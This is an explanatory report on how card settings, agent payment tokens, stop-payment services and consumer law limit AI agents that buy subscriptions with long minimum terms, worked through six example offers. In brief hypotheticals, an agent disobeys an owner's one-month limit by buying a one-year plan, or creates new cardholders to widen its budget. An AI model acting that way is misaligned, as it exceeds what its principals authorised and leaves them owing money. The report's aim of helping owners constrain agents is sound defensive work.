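But the permission's end date does not shorten the contract. If the company's agent used this permission for a version of offer C priced in pounds, the merchant would collect three payments of £16, and the bank would refuse the fourth. Nine payments would remain under the minimum term, so the company could still owe £144, or £72 if it chose to pay the exit fee. The permission would also allow the agent to prepay £15 for a year of service, because that amount fits within the first month's allowance. A permission with no end date may pay for a rolling plan that the company can leave at any time.

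The next table compares these fields. A "yes" means only that the field can hold the answer. Merchants may not always supply it, and the issuer may not have it when deciding on a charge.

| Field | Billing interval? | End of permission to charge? | Minimum term? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount and currency | No | No | No |
| Merchant name, identifier and category code | No | No | No |
| Stored-card, recurring and instalment markers | No, only that charges may repeat | No | No |
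| Itemised receipt line | Only if the description mentions it | Only if the description mentions it | Only if the description mentions it |
| 3-D Secure recurring frequency | Yes, as a minimum number of days | No | No |
| 3-D Secure recurring expiry | No | Yes | No |
| 3-D Secure instalment payment data | No | Only as a maximum number of charges | No |
| Apple Pay interval and end date | Yes | Yes, as the date of the final payment | No |
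| Apple Pay billing agreement | Only if the text mentions it | Only if the text mentions it | Only if the text mentions it |
| Google Pay recurring details | Yes | Yes, if the merchant gives a duration | No |
| UK variable recurring payment permission | No, only a maximum per period | Yes, if the permission has an end date | No |

None of the structured fields holds the minimum term. Merchants can state it only in free text, and they are not required to.

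### Why the term is missing

Card networks designed the authorisation request to check whether a card can pay a given amount now. If the merchant wants to charge again next month, it sends another request, and the issuer decides again. For this, the issuer needs to know about fraud, the available money and the merchant, but not about the contract. Google's wallet began with a similar assumption. Mengelt and colleagues explain that its earlier request format was mainly for immediate purchases by a customer, so merchants could not fully express their plans for later charges. The 3-D Secure fields help an issuer decide whether to challenge a cardholder, and a date on which charging ends is useful enough for that decision.

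Merchants would also have to do extra work and may gain little from it. To declare a term, a merchant has to keep it in its product catalogue, send it through the checkout and use a processor that can pass it on. The Recurly case shows that merchants can get even a simple interval wrong. Merchants have a reason to send stored-card markers, since Cybersource tells them to expect more approvals and fewer customer complaints. A term field could lead to fewer approvals, because an issuer might use it to decline a sale. Companies that earn money from long contracts and forgotten renewals have the least reason to declare the term.

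Privacy is a good argument against sending issuers full receipts, since an itemised list could reveal a person's medical subscriptions or political reading. Privacy is a weaker argument against sending the term alone, because "binding until 1 March" does not name the product. An issuer might still identify the plan from the term, merchant and price together, but it would learn much less than from a receipt.

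A useful field would have to include both dates used to calculate commitment length. It would need a distinct value for "no commitment", so a checker could treat an empty field as unknown. It should apply to single payments as well as recurring ones, or a ten-year domain registration paid for upfront would still pass. The issuer would also need the exit fee and any renewal terms to enforce the rest of the owner's rule.

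Processors and networks would also need to carry the field in the authorisation request, and issuers would need to pass it to the software that applies the owner's limits, so that it arrives before the payment is approved. The industry can agree on a format for a duration, as it has for the number of hotel nights, but that number is sent in data that usually arrives after approval.

Finally, a false declaration would need a consequence, because the issuer could not tell if a merchant entered one month and then held the customer to a year. Card networks could give the buyer a right to a refund when the contract exceeds the declared term, much as a buyer can now dispute a charge that exceeds the authorised amount. Newer protocols in which the seller states its terms to the agent before payment could supply the dates without changing the card messages, but they also depend on sellers being truthful.

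## Setting limits on virtual cards and agent tokens

Until merchants declare their terms in a form that software can check, owners must rely on the settings issuers already offer. These control which merchants can charge, how much, how often, and until when. None of them measures a contract's length, but a well-chosen spending limit can restrict it indirectly when the owner pays for a service in advance.

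Stripe's card-issuing service has most of these settings. According to Stripe's *Issuing for your business*, a company can create virtual cards for its own AI agents and join the standard programme without talking to sales. Suppose the small company with the newsletter does this. It wants its agent to buy offer A, the $20 monthly plan, and accepts that the plan will renew each month. The settings should allow offer A and refuse offers B to F.

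### Amount per charge and per period

Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* defines a spending limit as an amount, an interval and, optionally, a list of merchant categories. The interval can be a single authorisation, a day, a week, a month, a year or the card's whole life, according to Tessl, which publishes reference material for software libraries. Before approving a charge, Stripe converts any foreign currency and compares the amount with the limit.

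With a limit of $25 per charge, the card can pay for A but not for B, the $192 annual plan. An owner who sets no limit gets Stripe's default of $500 a day, which is enough for any one of the six offers.

A limit per charge does not stop an agent from making many small purchases, such as eight $25 top-ups that add up to offer F. A limit per period caps their total. At $25 a month, the agent can buy no more than $25 of credit in any month, although unused credit can still build up over several months.

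The spending limit's period should be no longer than the commitment the owner will accept. Twelve months of A cost $240 and B costs $192, so a yearly limit high enough for A also allows B. A monthly limit of $25 allows A but blocks B. An owner can also cap total spending over the card's life. With a $60 cap, the card pays for three months of A and declines the fourth charge.

Limits on total spending are less exact than limits on single charges. Stripe adds up spending on a best-effort basis, with a delay of up to 30 seconds, and an agent can complete several purchases in that time. Fees that a merchant adds later can also take the total over the limit. If a card has to pay several suppliers, the owner should therefore set a limit per charge as well as a monthly one.

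Stripe can apply limits to one card or to a cardholder, the person or company that holds the cards. A card's limits also count spending on the cards it replaces, and a cardholder's limits cover all of their cards. The cardholder limit is safer if the agent can create cards, because a new card for the same cardholder does not add to the budget. But the agent can also create cardholders if the account's permissions allow it, so the owner should withhold that permission.

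### How an amount stands in for a duration

When a merchant sells a service in advance, a longer period costs more, so a limit on the amount is also a limit on the number of months. Let *p* be the price of one month, *d* the discount for paying in advance and *C* the limit per charge. A prepayment for *n* months costs *n* × *p* × (1 − *d*), and it passes if this is no more than *C*. The longest prepayment that passes is therefore:

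**longest prepayment = floor(C ÷ (p × (1 − d))) months**

"Floor" means rounding down to a whole number. The next table applies the formula to four services with a 20% discount and a limit of $25.

| Monthly price | Price per month when prepaid | Longest prepayment that passes | Price of a year | Annual plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $16.00 | 1 month | $192.00 | Declined |
| $10 | $8.00 | 3 months | $96.00 | Declined |
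| $5 | $4.00 | 6 months | $48.00 | Declined |
| $2 | $1.60 | 15 months | $19.20 | Approved |

The same $25 limit that holds the agent to one month of a $20 service lets it buy more than a year of a $2 service. Merchants usually sell fixed periods, so in practice the agent could buy the $2 service for a year but not for two. The formula also assumes that the discount applies to every period. If a merchant charges full price for a single month, the owner has to check separately that *C* is at least *p*. For a $30 service that costs $24 a month after the discount, the formula gives one month, but the payment fails because the ordinary monthly plan costs $30.

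An owner can also start from the desired result. A limit allows the monthly plan and stops the annual one if it is at least *p* and less than 12 × *p* × (1 − *d*). With a 20% discount, the upper bound is 9.6 times the monthly price, so the limit for the mailing service can be anything from $20 to just under $192. If the merchant also sells three-month plans at the same discount, the limit must be below $48 to stop those too.

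This range is wide for one service, but it can disappear when a card pays for several. A card for both the $20 service and the $2 service needs a limit of at least $20 to pay for a month of the first, but below $19.20 to stop a year of the second. No amount meets both conditions, so the owner has to set a separate limit for each merchant.

Even then, a merchant may sell a cheap product alongside an expensive one. If the mailing service offers a $2 add-on, the agent could prepay it for a year under a limit meant for the $20 plan. Introductory offers cause a similar problem because they make *d* much larger. With 90% off the first year, a $20 service costs $24 for twelve months, which stays under the $25 limit.

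At offer D's price of $12 a year for a domain name, a $25 limit would stop the ten-year registration but allow a two-year one. To allow only one year, the owner needs a limit of at least $12 and less than $24.

The formula does not work for offer C, because it applies only when the agent pays for the whole commitment in one charge. C's monthly charges of $16 are smaller than A's, so any per-charge or monthly limit that allows A also allows C.

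### Merchant categories

An owner can give Stripe a list of allowed merchant categories or a list of blocked ones, but not both on the same card. In one of Stripe's examples, an agent that books travel gets a card that works only at airlines and hotels, so the agent can't use it to buy software subscriptions. An owner could also block categories in which long contracts are common, such as insurance premiums, equipment rental and membership organisations, which are all on Stripe's list.

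This approach fails when the agent needs something from a business that sells both short and long plans. If the owner allows the mailing service's code, A, B and C all pass, and if the owner blocks it, the agent can't buy A either.

Categories are more useful when combined with amounts. An owner might allow $25 per charge at software stores and $150 at hotels. These limits don't restrict categories the owner hasn't named, so Stripe advises pairing them with a list of allowed or blocked categories. Under the formula, one amount for all software stores would still be too high for the cheapest services among them.

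### One merchant per card

If a card works at only one merchant, the owner can set a spending limit that suits that merchant. Stripe can restrict cards by merchant identifier, but this control is in private preview, so customers have to request access. Without it, the owner's software can check the merchant's identifier against an approved one whenever the agent tries to pay.

The company in the example might create one card with a $25 monthly limit for the mailing service and another with a $15 limit per charge for the domain registrar. The agent could then buy A and register a name for one year at $12, but not buy B or register a name for two years. It could still buy C with the mailing-service card.

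The merchant restriction is valuable mainly because it makes a tight amount possible. By itself, it allows everything that the merchant sells.

### Single use

A single-use card stops working after one payment. On Stripe, the owner creates one by setting the number of payments to one, and Stripe cancels the card automatically when it reaches that number. Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls* explains what counts as a payment:

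- An approved request for more than $1 counts immediately.
- An approved request for $1 or less counts only if the merchant collects the money.
- A charge that the merchant submits without any authorisation request also counts.

Declined requests do not count, so an agent can try again after a failed payment.

Single-use cards prevent a subscription's next automatic charge. If the agent buys A, the card pays for the first month and Stripe declines the renewal, whether or not the mailing service then ends the plan. But single-use cards don't prevent long prepaid contracts, which also need only one payment. B, D and F can each be bought this way, and only a limit on the amount can stop them.

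Single-use cards work even less well for free trials. When the agent signs up for offer E, the mailing service may check the card by requesting $1 or less and never collecting it, which doesn't use up the card. On day 14, the service charges $192 for the annual plan, and that becomes the card's one permitted payment.

The owner may not notice the signup either. Merchants can check a card with a $0 request, and Stripe's *Issuing authorizations* gives free trials as an example. Stripe approves these requests by default if they pass basic security checks, and customers have to contact its support staff to see them. A $25 limit would still stop the $192 charge two weeks later, but it would not stop the agent from accepting the offer.

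A single-use card can be charged more than once. Network rules require Stripe to process a charge that a merchant submits without an authorisation request, even after Stripe has cancelled the card. In Stripe's example, a single-use card is charged $15 and then another $5, and the owner may have to dispute the second charge.

### Expiry

A card's expiry date does not reliably stop a subscription from charging it. Stripe permits recurring charges on expired cards. To prevent them, the owner has to cancel the card, which is permanent, or deactivate the cardholder. An owner who wants a card to work for only one afternoon should have software cancel it that evening.

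Link gives agents one-time cards with a deadline separate from the printed expiry date. In a sample from Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, the printed date is June 2029, but the card is valid for only 12 hours after the agent's request. The 12-hour deadline protects against theft much better than the printed date does, but it does not shorten any contract the agent signs in that time.

When Link asks the customer to approve a purchase, the customer can stop a long contract more effectively than any deadline could. The customer has 30 minutes to respond and sees a description of at least 100 characters, which the agent writes. Stripe requires the agent to explain what it is buying and why, but not to state how long the contract lasts. One of Stripe's sample descriptions mentions "a subscription" without giving its length.

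Owners can tell the agent to include the minimum term and the renewal price in every description. This makes mistakes easier to spot, but owners still depend on the agent to read the terms correctly.

### A live rule run by the owner

If a charge passes the card's fixed settings, the owner's software can make the final decision. If the software does not respond in time, Stripe approves or declines the charge according to a setting the owner chose in advance (Stripe, *Issuing real-time authorizations*). For a limit on commitments, that setting should be "decline", because otherwise the rule would not be enforced during an outage.

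The request does not include the length of the contract, but the rule can use information the owner already has. Stripe lets owners attach notes to a card and includes them in each request. Its sample notes contain an order number and the name of an allowed merchant. The company could work out beforehand how long plan A lasts, create a card for that plan, and put the merchant's identifier and the price in the card's notes. The rule would then approve a charge only if the merchant matched and the amount was exactly $20.

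An exact price is far more selective than a maximum because it roughly identifies the plan. It blocks C, at $16, and the annual plan for the $2 add-on, at $19.20, because neither amount matches. No maximum could block both and still allow A.

The method fails if the merchant sells another plan at the same price. If the mailing service also had a one-year contract for $20 a month, the rule would allow it as well as A. Tax, discount codes and exchange rates can also change the price of the right plan, causing the rule to block it. The owner can allow for this with a small range, such as $20 to $22, but a wider range is more likely to include the price of another plan.

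A hotel may ask to increase an approved amount when a guest orders room service, and Stripe sends that increase to the rule as a new request. If the rule checks only the increase, a merchant could turn a small approved charge into a large one in steps, so the rule should compare the new total with the limit.

The live rule may also be unavailable. Bridge, whose cards draw money from blockchain wallets, does not support it by default because its transactions take too long to submit. For some Stripe customers with their own range of card numbers, the card network can approve charges when Stripe does not respond. An owner should therefore keep the fixed limits even if the live rule is stricter.

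### Shared Payment Tokens

With a virtual card, the owner has to combine several settings to restrict one purchase. An agent token carries the restrictions with it. Stripe's version is the Shared Payment Token, and a payment works as follows:

1. The application that runs the agent keeps the owner's payment method in its Stripe account.
2. The application asks Stripe for a token and names the payment method, the seller, the currency and a maximum amount, called `max_amount`. It can add an expiry time, `expires_at`.
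3. The agent gives the token to the seller, who uses it to create a payment.
4. Stripe checks the payment against the token's limits. It deactivates the token when the seller has used up the amount or the expiry time has passed.

Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken* lists the maximum amount as required and the expiry time as optional. The sample token has a $10 maximum and expires 24 hours after creation.

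Because each token names a seller, an owner can use the formula with a different amount for each seller. A $20 token for the mailing service would cover A and the first $16 of C, but not B.

A token's maximum limits the commitment only if software outside the agent's control sets it or caps it at the owner's figure for that seller. Stripe tells the agent to set the maximum to the transaction total, so an agent that picked B by mistake would create a token for $192, and the payment would pass. The maximum would still protect the customer from an overcharge.

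The `setup_future_usage` field records an intention to save the payment method for later charges. Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* gives it one possible value, `on_session`, which covers later purchases while the customer is present at the checkout. Automatic renewals happen without the customer present, so this value does not cover them.

The other field, `recurring_interval`, appears in a preview version of Stripe's library for the Ruby programming language. A reference page for that library, *Class*, defines it as the interval at which the token's spending limit resets. With a maximum of $20 and a monthly reset, the seller could collect $20 every month, or about $120 in total if the token expired after six months. If the token had no expiry time, the permission would never end. Stripe's page on creating tokens does not list the field.

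A recurring token suits A well because it allows the monthly renewals but blocks a year's prepayment. It suits C equally well because both offers bill monthly, matching the token's reset, and the check doesn't include the minimum term.

The protection also depends on how the seller uses the token. Orb, which makes billing software, charges a stored token before any other payment method. If the payment fails, Orb does not try the customer's ordinary card, because that would bypass the token's limits. Lago, another billing company, uses the token only if the customer has no other payment method on file, as its *Shared Payment Tokens* describes.

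An owner who wants to rely on a token should therefore remove older cards from their account with the supplier. If the supplier uses Lago, adding a card later causes the same problem, because Lago switches to the new card on the next invoice.

Stripe added these tokens to its API in its 22 April 2026 release. They are still in preview, which Stripe's guide for sellers calls private and Lago calls public. Orb's support for them is in private preview, according to Orb's *Support for agentic commerce tokens*. The tokens that agents obtain through Link work only once, as Stripe's *Pay machine-payment businesses* explains, so they cannot pay for renewals.

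### Delegated payment in the Agentic Commerce Protocol

The Agentic Commerce Protocol is a specification from OpenAI and Stripe for purchases inside AI assistants such as ChatGPT. When a user approves a purchase, the assistant's operator sends the merchant's payment processor the card details and an "allowance" that limits what the merchant may charge. The processor returns a token that the merchant can use within those limits.

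The sample allowance in the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* has six fields: a reason (`one_time`), a maximum amount ($100), a currency, a checkout session, a merchant and an expiry time. The payment processor Adyen requires all six. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes the token as single-use and restricted by the amount and expiry.

This allowance is narrower than a Shared Payment Token that names only a seller, because it is tied to a checkout session. If the user approves a checkout for A, the merchant is not supposed to use the token for a separate checkout for B. But if the agent included B in the original checkout, the allowance covers B. "One time" refers to the number of charges, so the allowance can cover a ten-year domain registration as well as a month of newsletters.

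Worldpay's version of this flow accepts only guest card payments and does not create a stored card token, so it is unsuitable for automatic renewals. It also leaves out 3-D Secure, so these payments lack the recurring frequency field, which could have revealed B's annual renewal.

Mastercard's *Level 3 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for merchants, lists the protocol as active but notes that it has "pivoted to retailer app model". An owner should check which assistants and merchants still use delegated payment before setting a limit that depends on it.

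### Mastercard and Visa agent tokens

Card networks have long replaced stored card numbers with network tokens, which merchants can use without holding the real number. Mastercard and Visa now provide similar tokens for agents, Visa through its Visa Intelligent Commerce programme. According to American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce*, Stripe has extended Shared Payment Tokens to include both networks' agent tokens and already processes payments with them for supported agents.

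Mastercard's guide shows how a token could accompany a record of what the consumer wants. The agent summarises the consumer's instructions, and the order lists the items, the merchant, the total and when the authorisation expires. The merchant compares the cart with this record before taking payment. Mastercard calls the example "directional and conceptual only", so merchants may not receive exactly these fields.

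No field is specifically for a minimum term. The expiry time applies to the authorisation, as with the other tokens. A merchant could put the term in the optional field for other item attributes, for which Mastercard gives size, colour and weight as examples. The comparison would then detect a one-year plan in the cart when the consumer had asked for one month, if both records stated the term in the same way. If the term is missing, the merchant can confirm the item and price and still sell a commitment of the wrong length.

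An owner using Visa's tokens should ask the provider which limits the owner can set and who enforces them. A maximum amount on a token has the same strengths and weaknesses as one on a card, whichever network provides the token.

Stripe also lets owners create a Shared Payment Token, or a Visa or Mastercard agent token, from a virtual card it has issued. The payment then draws on that card, so the card's own limits should still apply if the agent sets the token's limits too loosely. The next table shows how far each instrument has progressed.

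| Instrument | Main limits | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe virtual card | Amount, category, country and number of payments | Live, but the merchant-identifier control is in private preview |
| Link one-time card | Amount of the approved purchase, one use | Live for customers in the United States and Canada |
| Shared Payment Token | Seller, currency, amount and expiry | Preview |
| Recurring Shared Payment Token | The same limits, with an amount that resets | Preview |
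| Agentic Commerce Protocol allowance | Checkout, merchant, amount and expiry | Active, with support that varies by processor |
| Mastercard and Visa agent tokens | Set by the network and token provider | Live through Stripe for supported agents |

### The settings applied to the six offers

The last table shows the result of each setting on its own, so amount limits apply to any merchant unless the row names one. The mailing service sells A, B, C and E, while D and F come from merchants in other categories. "Misses" means the setting lets through an offer it should refuse. "Late" means the agent can start the trial in E, but the $192 charge fails on day 14.

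Two results look better than they are. The merchant and category restrictions block D and F whatever their length, so they would also block a one-year domain registration that the owner permits. The $25 limits work on B, D, E and F only because those offers are expensive. If every price were a tenth as high, B and the paid plan in E would cost $19.20, D would cost $12 and F would cost $20, and the limits would not block any of them.

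| Setting | A: monthly plan | B: prepaid year | C: one-year minimum, paid monthly | D: ten-year domain | E: trial, then B | F: $200 credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 per charge | Allows | Blocks | Misses | Blocks | Late | Blocks |
| $25 per month | Allows | Blocks | Misses | Blocks | Late | Blocks |
| $250 per year | Allows | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Mailing service's category only | Allows | Misses | Misses | Blocks | Misses | Blocks |
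| Mailing service only | Allows | Misses | Misses | Blocks | Misses | Blocks |
| Single use | Wrongly blocks renewals | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Card expiry after one month | Allows | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Live rule: mailing service, exactly $20 | Allows | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Late | Blocks |
| One-time token: mailing service, up to $20 | Wrongly blocks renewals | Blocks | Misses | Blocks | Late | Blocks |
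| Monthly token: mailing service, up to $20 | Allows | Blocks | Misses | Blocks | Late | Blocks |

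## What continues after the card is blocked

Blocking a card stops a merchant from collecting money through it, but the contract between the merchant and the owner stays in force. Visa offers banks a service for stopping payments, but warns that using it does not release cardholders from any legal duty to pay the merchant.

Suppose the company's agent signs up for offer C, the one-year plan at $16 a month, with a token that expires after the first payment. A month later, the mailing service tries to collect the second $16 and fails. The company still owes the eleven payments left in the minimum term, $176 in total, as they fall due, unless it pays the $88 exit fee. Depending on its terms, the mailing service might suspend the account, send invoices, demand the whole balance at once or pass the debt to a collection agency.

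Waiting makes leaving more expensive. If the company notices only after three failed payments, it owes $48 for those months and an exit fee of $64, half of the $128 left on the plan. Including the first payment, the total cost is also $128, which is $24 more than if the company had left immediately. Late fees could add to that.

Owners can sometimes challenge an exit fee. In June 2024, the US government sued Adobe, alleging that the company hid the exit fee on its yearly plan that customers pay for monthly. Courts may also refuse to enforce a fee that amounts to a penalty. But if the merchant stated the fee clearly, few companies will bother to contest $88.

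Under offer A, when a monthly renewal fails, the merchant usually retries the card for a few days and then ends the service. Under offer B, the merchant already has the $192, so closing the card can only prevent the renewal a year later.

The next table shows the position if the owner closes the card the day after the purchase and does nothing else.

| Offer | Already paid | What the merchant may still claim |
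|---|---|---|
| A: monthly plan | $20 | Normally nothing |
| B: prepaid year | $192 | Normally nothing |
| C: one-year minimum, paid monthly | $16 | $176, or $88 if the owner leaves at once |
| D: ten-year domain | $120 | Nothing |
| E: trial, then B | $0 | Up to $192, if the terms make the annual plan binding when the trial ends |
| F: $200 credit | $200 | Nothing |

Many merchants end a trial when the first charge fails, but the owner of E shouldn't count on it. Cancelling during the trial costs nothing.

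### How charges reach a new card

Replacing a card is less effective at stopping subscriptions than closing it, because the networks run account updaters, which pass new card details to merchants. The issuer reports the change to the network. According to Visa, the merchant or its bank asks for the latest details before charging a stored card. Mastercard also lets merchants sign up for notice of changes to a particular card. Merchants in Visa's service update their billing files within five days of receiving new details, according to Visa's fact sheet for merchants. The next charge goes to the new card, even though the owner never gave the merchant its number.

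Visa's *VAU Issuer Services* lists lost cards, stolen cards and account changes requested by the cardholder among the changes that issuers report. Asking the bank for a new number is therefore a poor way to escape a subscription, because the updater can pass that number to the merchant. American Banker's *Fraud charges hit replacement cards, frustrating consumers* describes complaints from customers who found unauthorised charges on their new cards. If the issuer closes the account without replacing it, the updater can tell the merchant that the account is closed.

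The domain registrar GoDaddy updates a customer's payment profile when it receives new details and then attempts the charge. So an owner who replaces a card could still pay to renew a domain name that the agent registered. American Express instead matches the old card to the new one internally and processes the charge without giving the merchant the new number, according to GoDaddy.

Coverage varies, so owners need to ask their card provider. *Mastercard Automatic Billing Updater FAQs*, from the American bank FSB, states that Mastercard requires the service for all consumer and business cards, but that customers can opt out. Merchants choose whether to take part and how often to check for changes. The card programme described in GreenFi's *What is the Mastercard® Automated Billing Updater and can I opt out?* enrols physical cards but not virtual ones, which is better for an agent's cards.

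Merchants that store a network token can keep charging it after the card is replaced, without using an updater. The network keeps the link between the token and the account, and it can connect the same token to the new card. The merchant may not notice the change. When closing a card, the owner should ask the issuer to delete its tokens too.

*Upcoming Billing Change*, a notice from the payment processor TabaPay, says that some issuers temporarily approve recurring payments on outdated Mastercard details to avoid inconveniencing customers. Charges that a merchant submits without authorisation can also go through on a cancelled card.

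### What the issuer can stop

An issuer can block payments to one merchant without blocking the whole card. With Visa's Stop Payment Service, the issuer registers an instruction containing the card number, a merchant identifier and a range of dates, and Visa checks later charges against it. According to Visa, the instruction can pause a payment until the end of the following month or stop it for up to 60 months. The service covers clearing and settlement as well as authorisation, so it may catch charges that a merchant submits without requesting authorisation.

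The instruction blocks a charge only if the charge matches it. An issuer can add a minimum and maximum amount, but with a $20 maximum for offer C, the instruction blocks the $16 instalments but not an $88 exit fee. A charge might also get through if the merchant starts using a different identifier.

Visa's Stop Payment Service is mainly for merchant-initiated payments. It usually doesn't affect purchases the customer starts, according to *What is the Visa Stop Payment Service (VSPS)?*, a help page from the processor Checkout.com. If the agent still has the card, it may be able to buy the same plan again, so the owner also needs to take away the agent's access.

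Only issuers can use the service directly. A company whose virtual cards come from another provider has to ask whether that provider supports it. If it doesn't, a live rule that declines the merchant can stop many of the same charges, but not those submitted without authorisation.

Mastercard's *Cancel with Payment Stop* describes a process in which the customer asks to cancel and, if the request fails, Mastercard's system automatically stops payments to the merchant. The contract may still be active after payments stop, and in some cases the customer has to contact the merchant to finish cancelling.

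Minna Technologies' *Use of stop payment instructions* describes a similar service, which sends Visa a stop instruction with each cancellation request. It warns that a binding period can prevent immediate cancellation, and says customers can unblock payments to avoid breaching the contract. A customer with offer C would be in this position.

| Measure | What it stops | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
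| Replacing the card | Charges from merchants that don't get the new details | Charges through updaters and network tokens |
| Closing the card without a replacement | Most new charges | Charges submitted without authorisation, and the debt |
| Blocking updates to one merchant | New card details reaching that merchant | Charges on details it already has, and the debt |
| Visa stop instruction | Matching charges from one merchant | New purchases by the agent, and the debt |
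| Mastercard payment stop | Payments to the merchant after a failed cancellation | A contract that is still active |

Visa explains that the third measure only withholds updated details and does not make Visa decline a transaction.

### When an agent's purchase binds its owner

In the United States, an owner has a weak argument that a contract is void because no human agreed to it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by every state except New York, software acting for the two sides can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what it did. The Act defines an "electronic agent" broadly enough to include an AI agent, since the definition covers programs that act without human review. The official comments treat such a program as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects these contracts,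 as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

The model law has an exception for mistakes, but it probably won't help much. Individuals can undo an error they made while dealing with someone else's automated system if the system gave them no chance to correct it. They must also report the error promptly and not have benefited from the purchase. When an agent misreads a page, it is unclear whether an individual has made an error. Most online checkouts also show the order for review before payment, which gives the buyer a chance to correct it.

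The outcome is less certain when an agent disobeys its owner. Suppose the company tells its agent to buy nothing longer than a month, and the agent buys offer C. The mailing service can argue that it could not have known about the instruction and that the company chose to give the agent a means of payment. The company would have a stronger case if the service had received the limit and ignored it.

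Courts have ruled on related disputes over other software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal refused to treat cryptocurrency trades as void for mistake, although programs had made them at about 250 times the market price. The court considered what the programmer knew, because the program was deterministic. That reasoning is harder to apply to an agent built on a language model, whose programmer does not specify each choice. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for wrong information from its website's chatbot. Neither case involved an AI agent buying something for its owner, but both give owners reason to expect to be held responsible for what their software does.

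### Cancellation rights in the United States

The United States has no general federal rule that makes subscriptions as easy to cancel as to start. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, adopted such a "click-to-cancel" rule in 2024. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the FTC had not completed a required analysis of its economic effects, as Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026) explains. The decision brought back the original 1973 rule, which covers only "prenotification" plans, such as product-of-the-month clubs, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*.

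The FTC restarted its negative option rulemaking on 11 March 2026. Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026) reports that the notice contained no draft rule and asked whether a new one was needed. Comments were due by 13 April. Mondaq's *New York City’s Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026), published in the summer, reports that the FTC had not announced a replacement rule or a timetable.

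For now, the FTC relies mainly on its general power against unfair and deceptive practices and on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010. The act requires online sellers of renewing plans to disclose the important terms before taking billing details, obtain informed consent and provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. It does not give buyers a general right to a refund or ban a one-year minimum term.

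About 30 states have their own laws, according to Mondaq, and New York City has had a rule since 1 October 2026. Businesses that sell to consumers there must disclose the amount and frequency of charges and the deadline for cancelling, and must make cancelling as simple as signing up. For a plan like offer B, they must also send a renewal notice between 45 and 15 days before the cancellation deadline. The notice could prevent a second year's payment, but it does not recover the money already paid for the first year.

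### Cancellation rights in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Consumers in the EU can generally withdraw from an online contract within 14 days, with exceptions. Since 19 June 2026, traders have had to provide an online function for withdrawing and keep it available throughout that period, as Mondaq's *UK subscriptions rules set to be delayed to autumn 2026* explains. If the service began at the consumer's request, the consumer may have to pay for the part already supplied. After the 14 days, the consumer can no longer use this right to leave a one-year contract.

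UK consumers can already cancel most online purchases within 14 days, and broader rules for subscriptions are due to start on 1 January 2027. Subscription Compass' *UK subscription rules January 2027* reports that on 5 December 2026 the detailed regulations were still drafts awaiting Parliament's approval. *The Consumer Subscription Contracts (Cancellation and Information) Regulations 2026* apply only to new contracts, and Lewis Silkin's *Unsubscribe From Confusion* (2026) confirms that an older contract does not come under the rules just because it renews after 1 January 2027.

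The new rules would give consumers 14 days to cancel after signing up, and another 14 days after a free or discounted trial becomes a paid plan and after any renewal for 12 months or more. Refunds for services are normally proportionate. If an agent bought offer B for £192 and the consumer cancelled after ten days, a refund based on time would be about £186.74. The trader may calculate the proportion in another way, but can deduct nothing if it failed to provide the required cooling-off information. A consumer with offer E could also get a proportionate refund by cancelling within 14 days after the trial became the annual plan.

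After the cooling-off period, ending a contract usually means stopping its renewal. Legal 500's *U.K.’s Subscription Contract Rules Take Effect On January 1, 2027* (2026) notes that supply and payment continue for a time after a consumer does this. A consumer who ended offer C in its third month would normally still owe either the payments for the rest of the year or the exit fee. However, if the trader breaks certain duties, such as the duty to give key information before the sale, the consumer can cancel, generally within 12 months.

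Under the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, a consumer can end a subscription by notifying the trader, which is particularly useful when an agent opened the account and the owner can't find the login. Lewis Silkin explains that a clear email is enough, though the trader must also provide a straightforward way to leave online. The trader then has to confirm the end date in writing, within 24 hours if the consumer ended the contract online.

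### What businesses lack

The company in these examples would have few of these rights. According to Mondaq's *UK Subscription Contract Rules Now Start In January 2027*, the UK subscription rules protect individuals acting wholly or mainly outside their trade or profession, so they don't cover sales between businesses. The EU's 14-day right is also limited to consumers. A company whose agent prepays for offer B therefore has no general right to change its mind in the UK or the EU.

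American protections are mostly for consumers too. The federal rule that the court struck down would also have covered sales to businesses. Without it, a company depends largely on the contract, any state law that covers businesses and the merchant's goodwill. Before letting an agent buy from a supplier, the company can try to negotiate a refund window or a cap on exit fees.

Card network rules may also help business customers. Mastercard's standards for subscription merchants took effect on 22 September 2022, according to its *Subscription/Recurring Payments and Negative Option Billing Merchants*. They require merchants to let customers cancel online and to send a receipt with cancellation instructions after every charge, as a Mastercard presentation sets out. A finance team that discovers an unfamiliar subscription can look for these receipts in the mailbox the agent used. The standards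 make cancelling easier but don't remove a minimum term.

### When a dispute can recover money

A dispute with the issuer is most likely to succeed when the merchant keeps charging after the contract has ended. Quavo's *Recurring Transaction*, a guide from a company that makes dispute software, lists several grounds for reversing a recurring Mastercard payment, including these:

- The cardholder told the merchant to cancel, and the merchant continued to bill.
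- The cardholder did not know that they were agreeing to recurring payments.
- The issuer had listed the account in Mastercard's Payment Cancellation Service before the charge.

If the company cancels offer A and the mailing service charges another $20 the next month, the first ground fits well. The company needs proof of when it cancelled. Defence Bank's *How do I stop or cancel an existing recurring payment* advises the Australian bank's customers to contact the merchant at least 15 days before the next payment and keep a copy of the request.

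The second ground is less certain when an agent makes the purchase. In offer E, the agent's owner may not have known that the trial would renew, but the agent may have seen and accepted the terms. Banks that treat an agent's actions as the customer's own may reject the argument. A signed mandate could help by showing what the owner had allowed the agent to buy.

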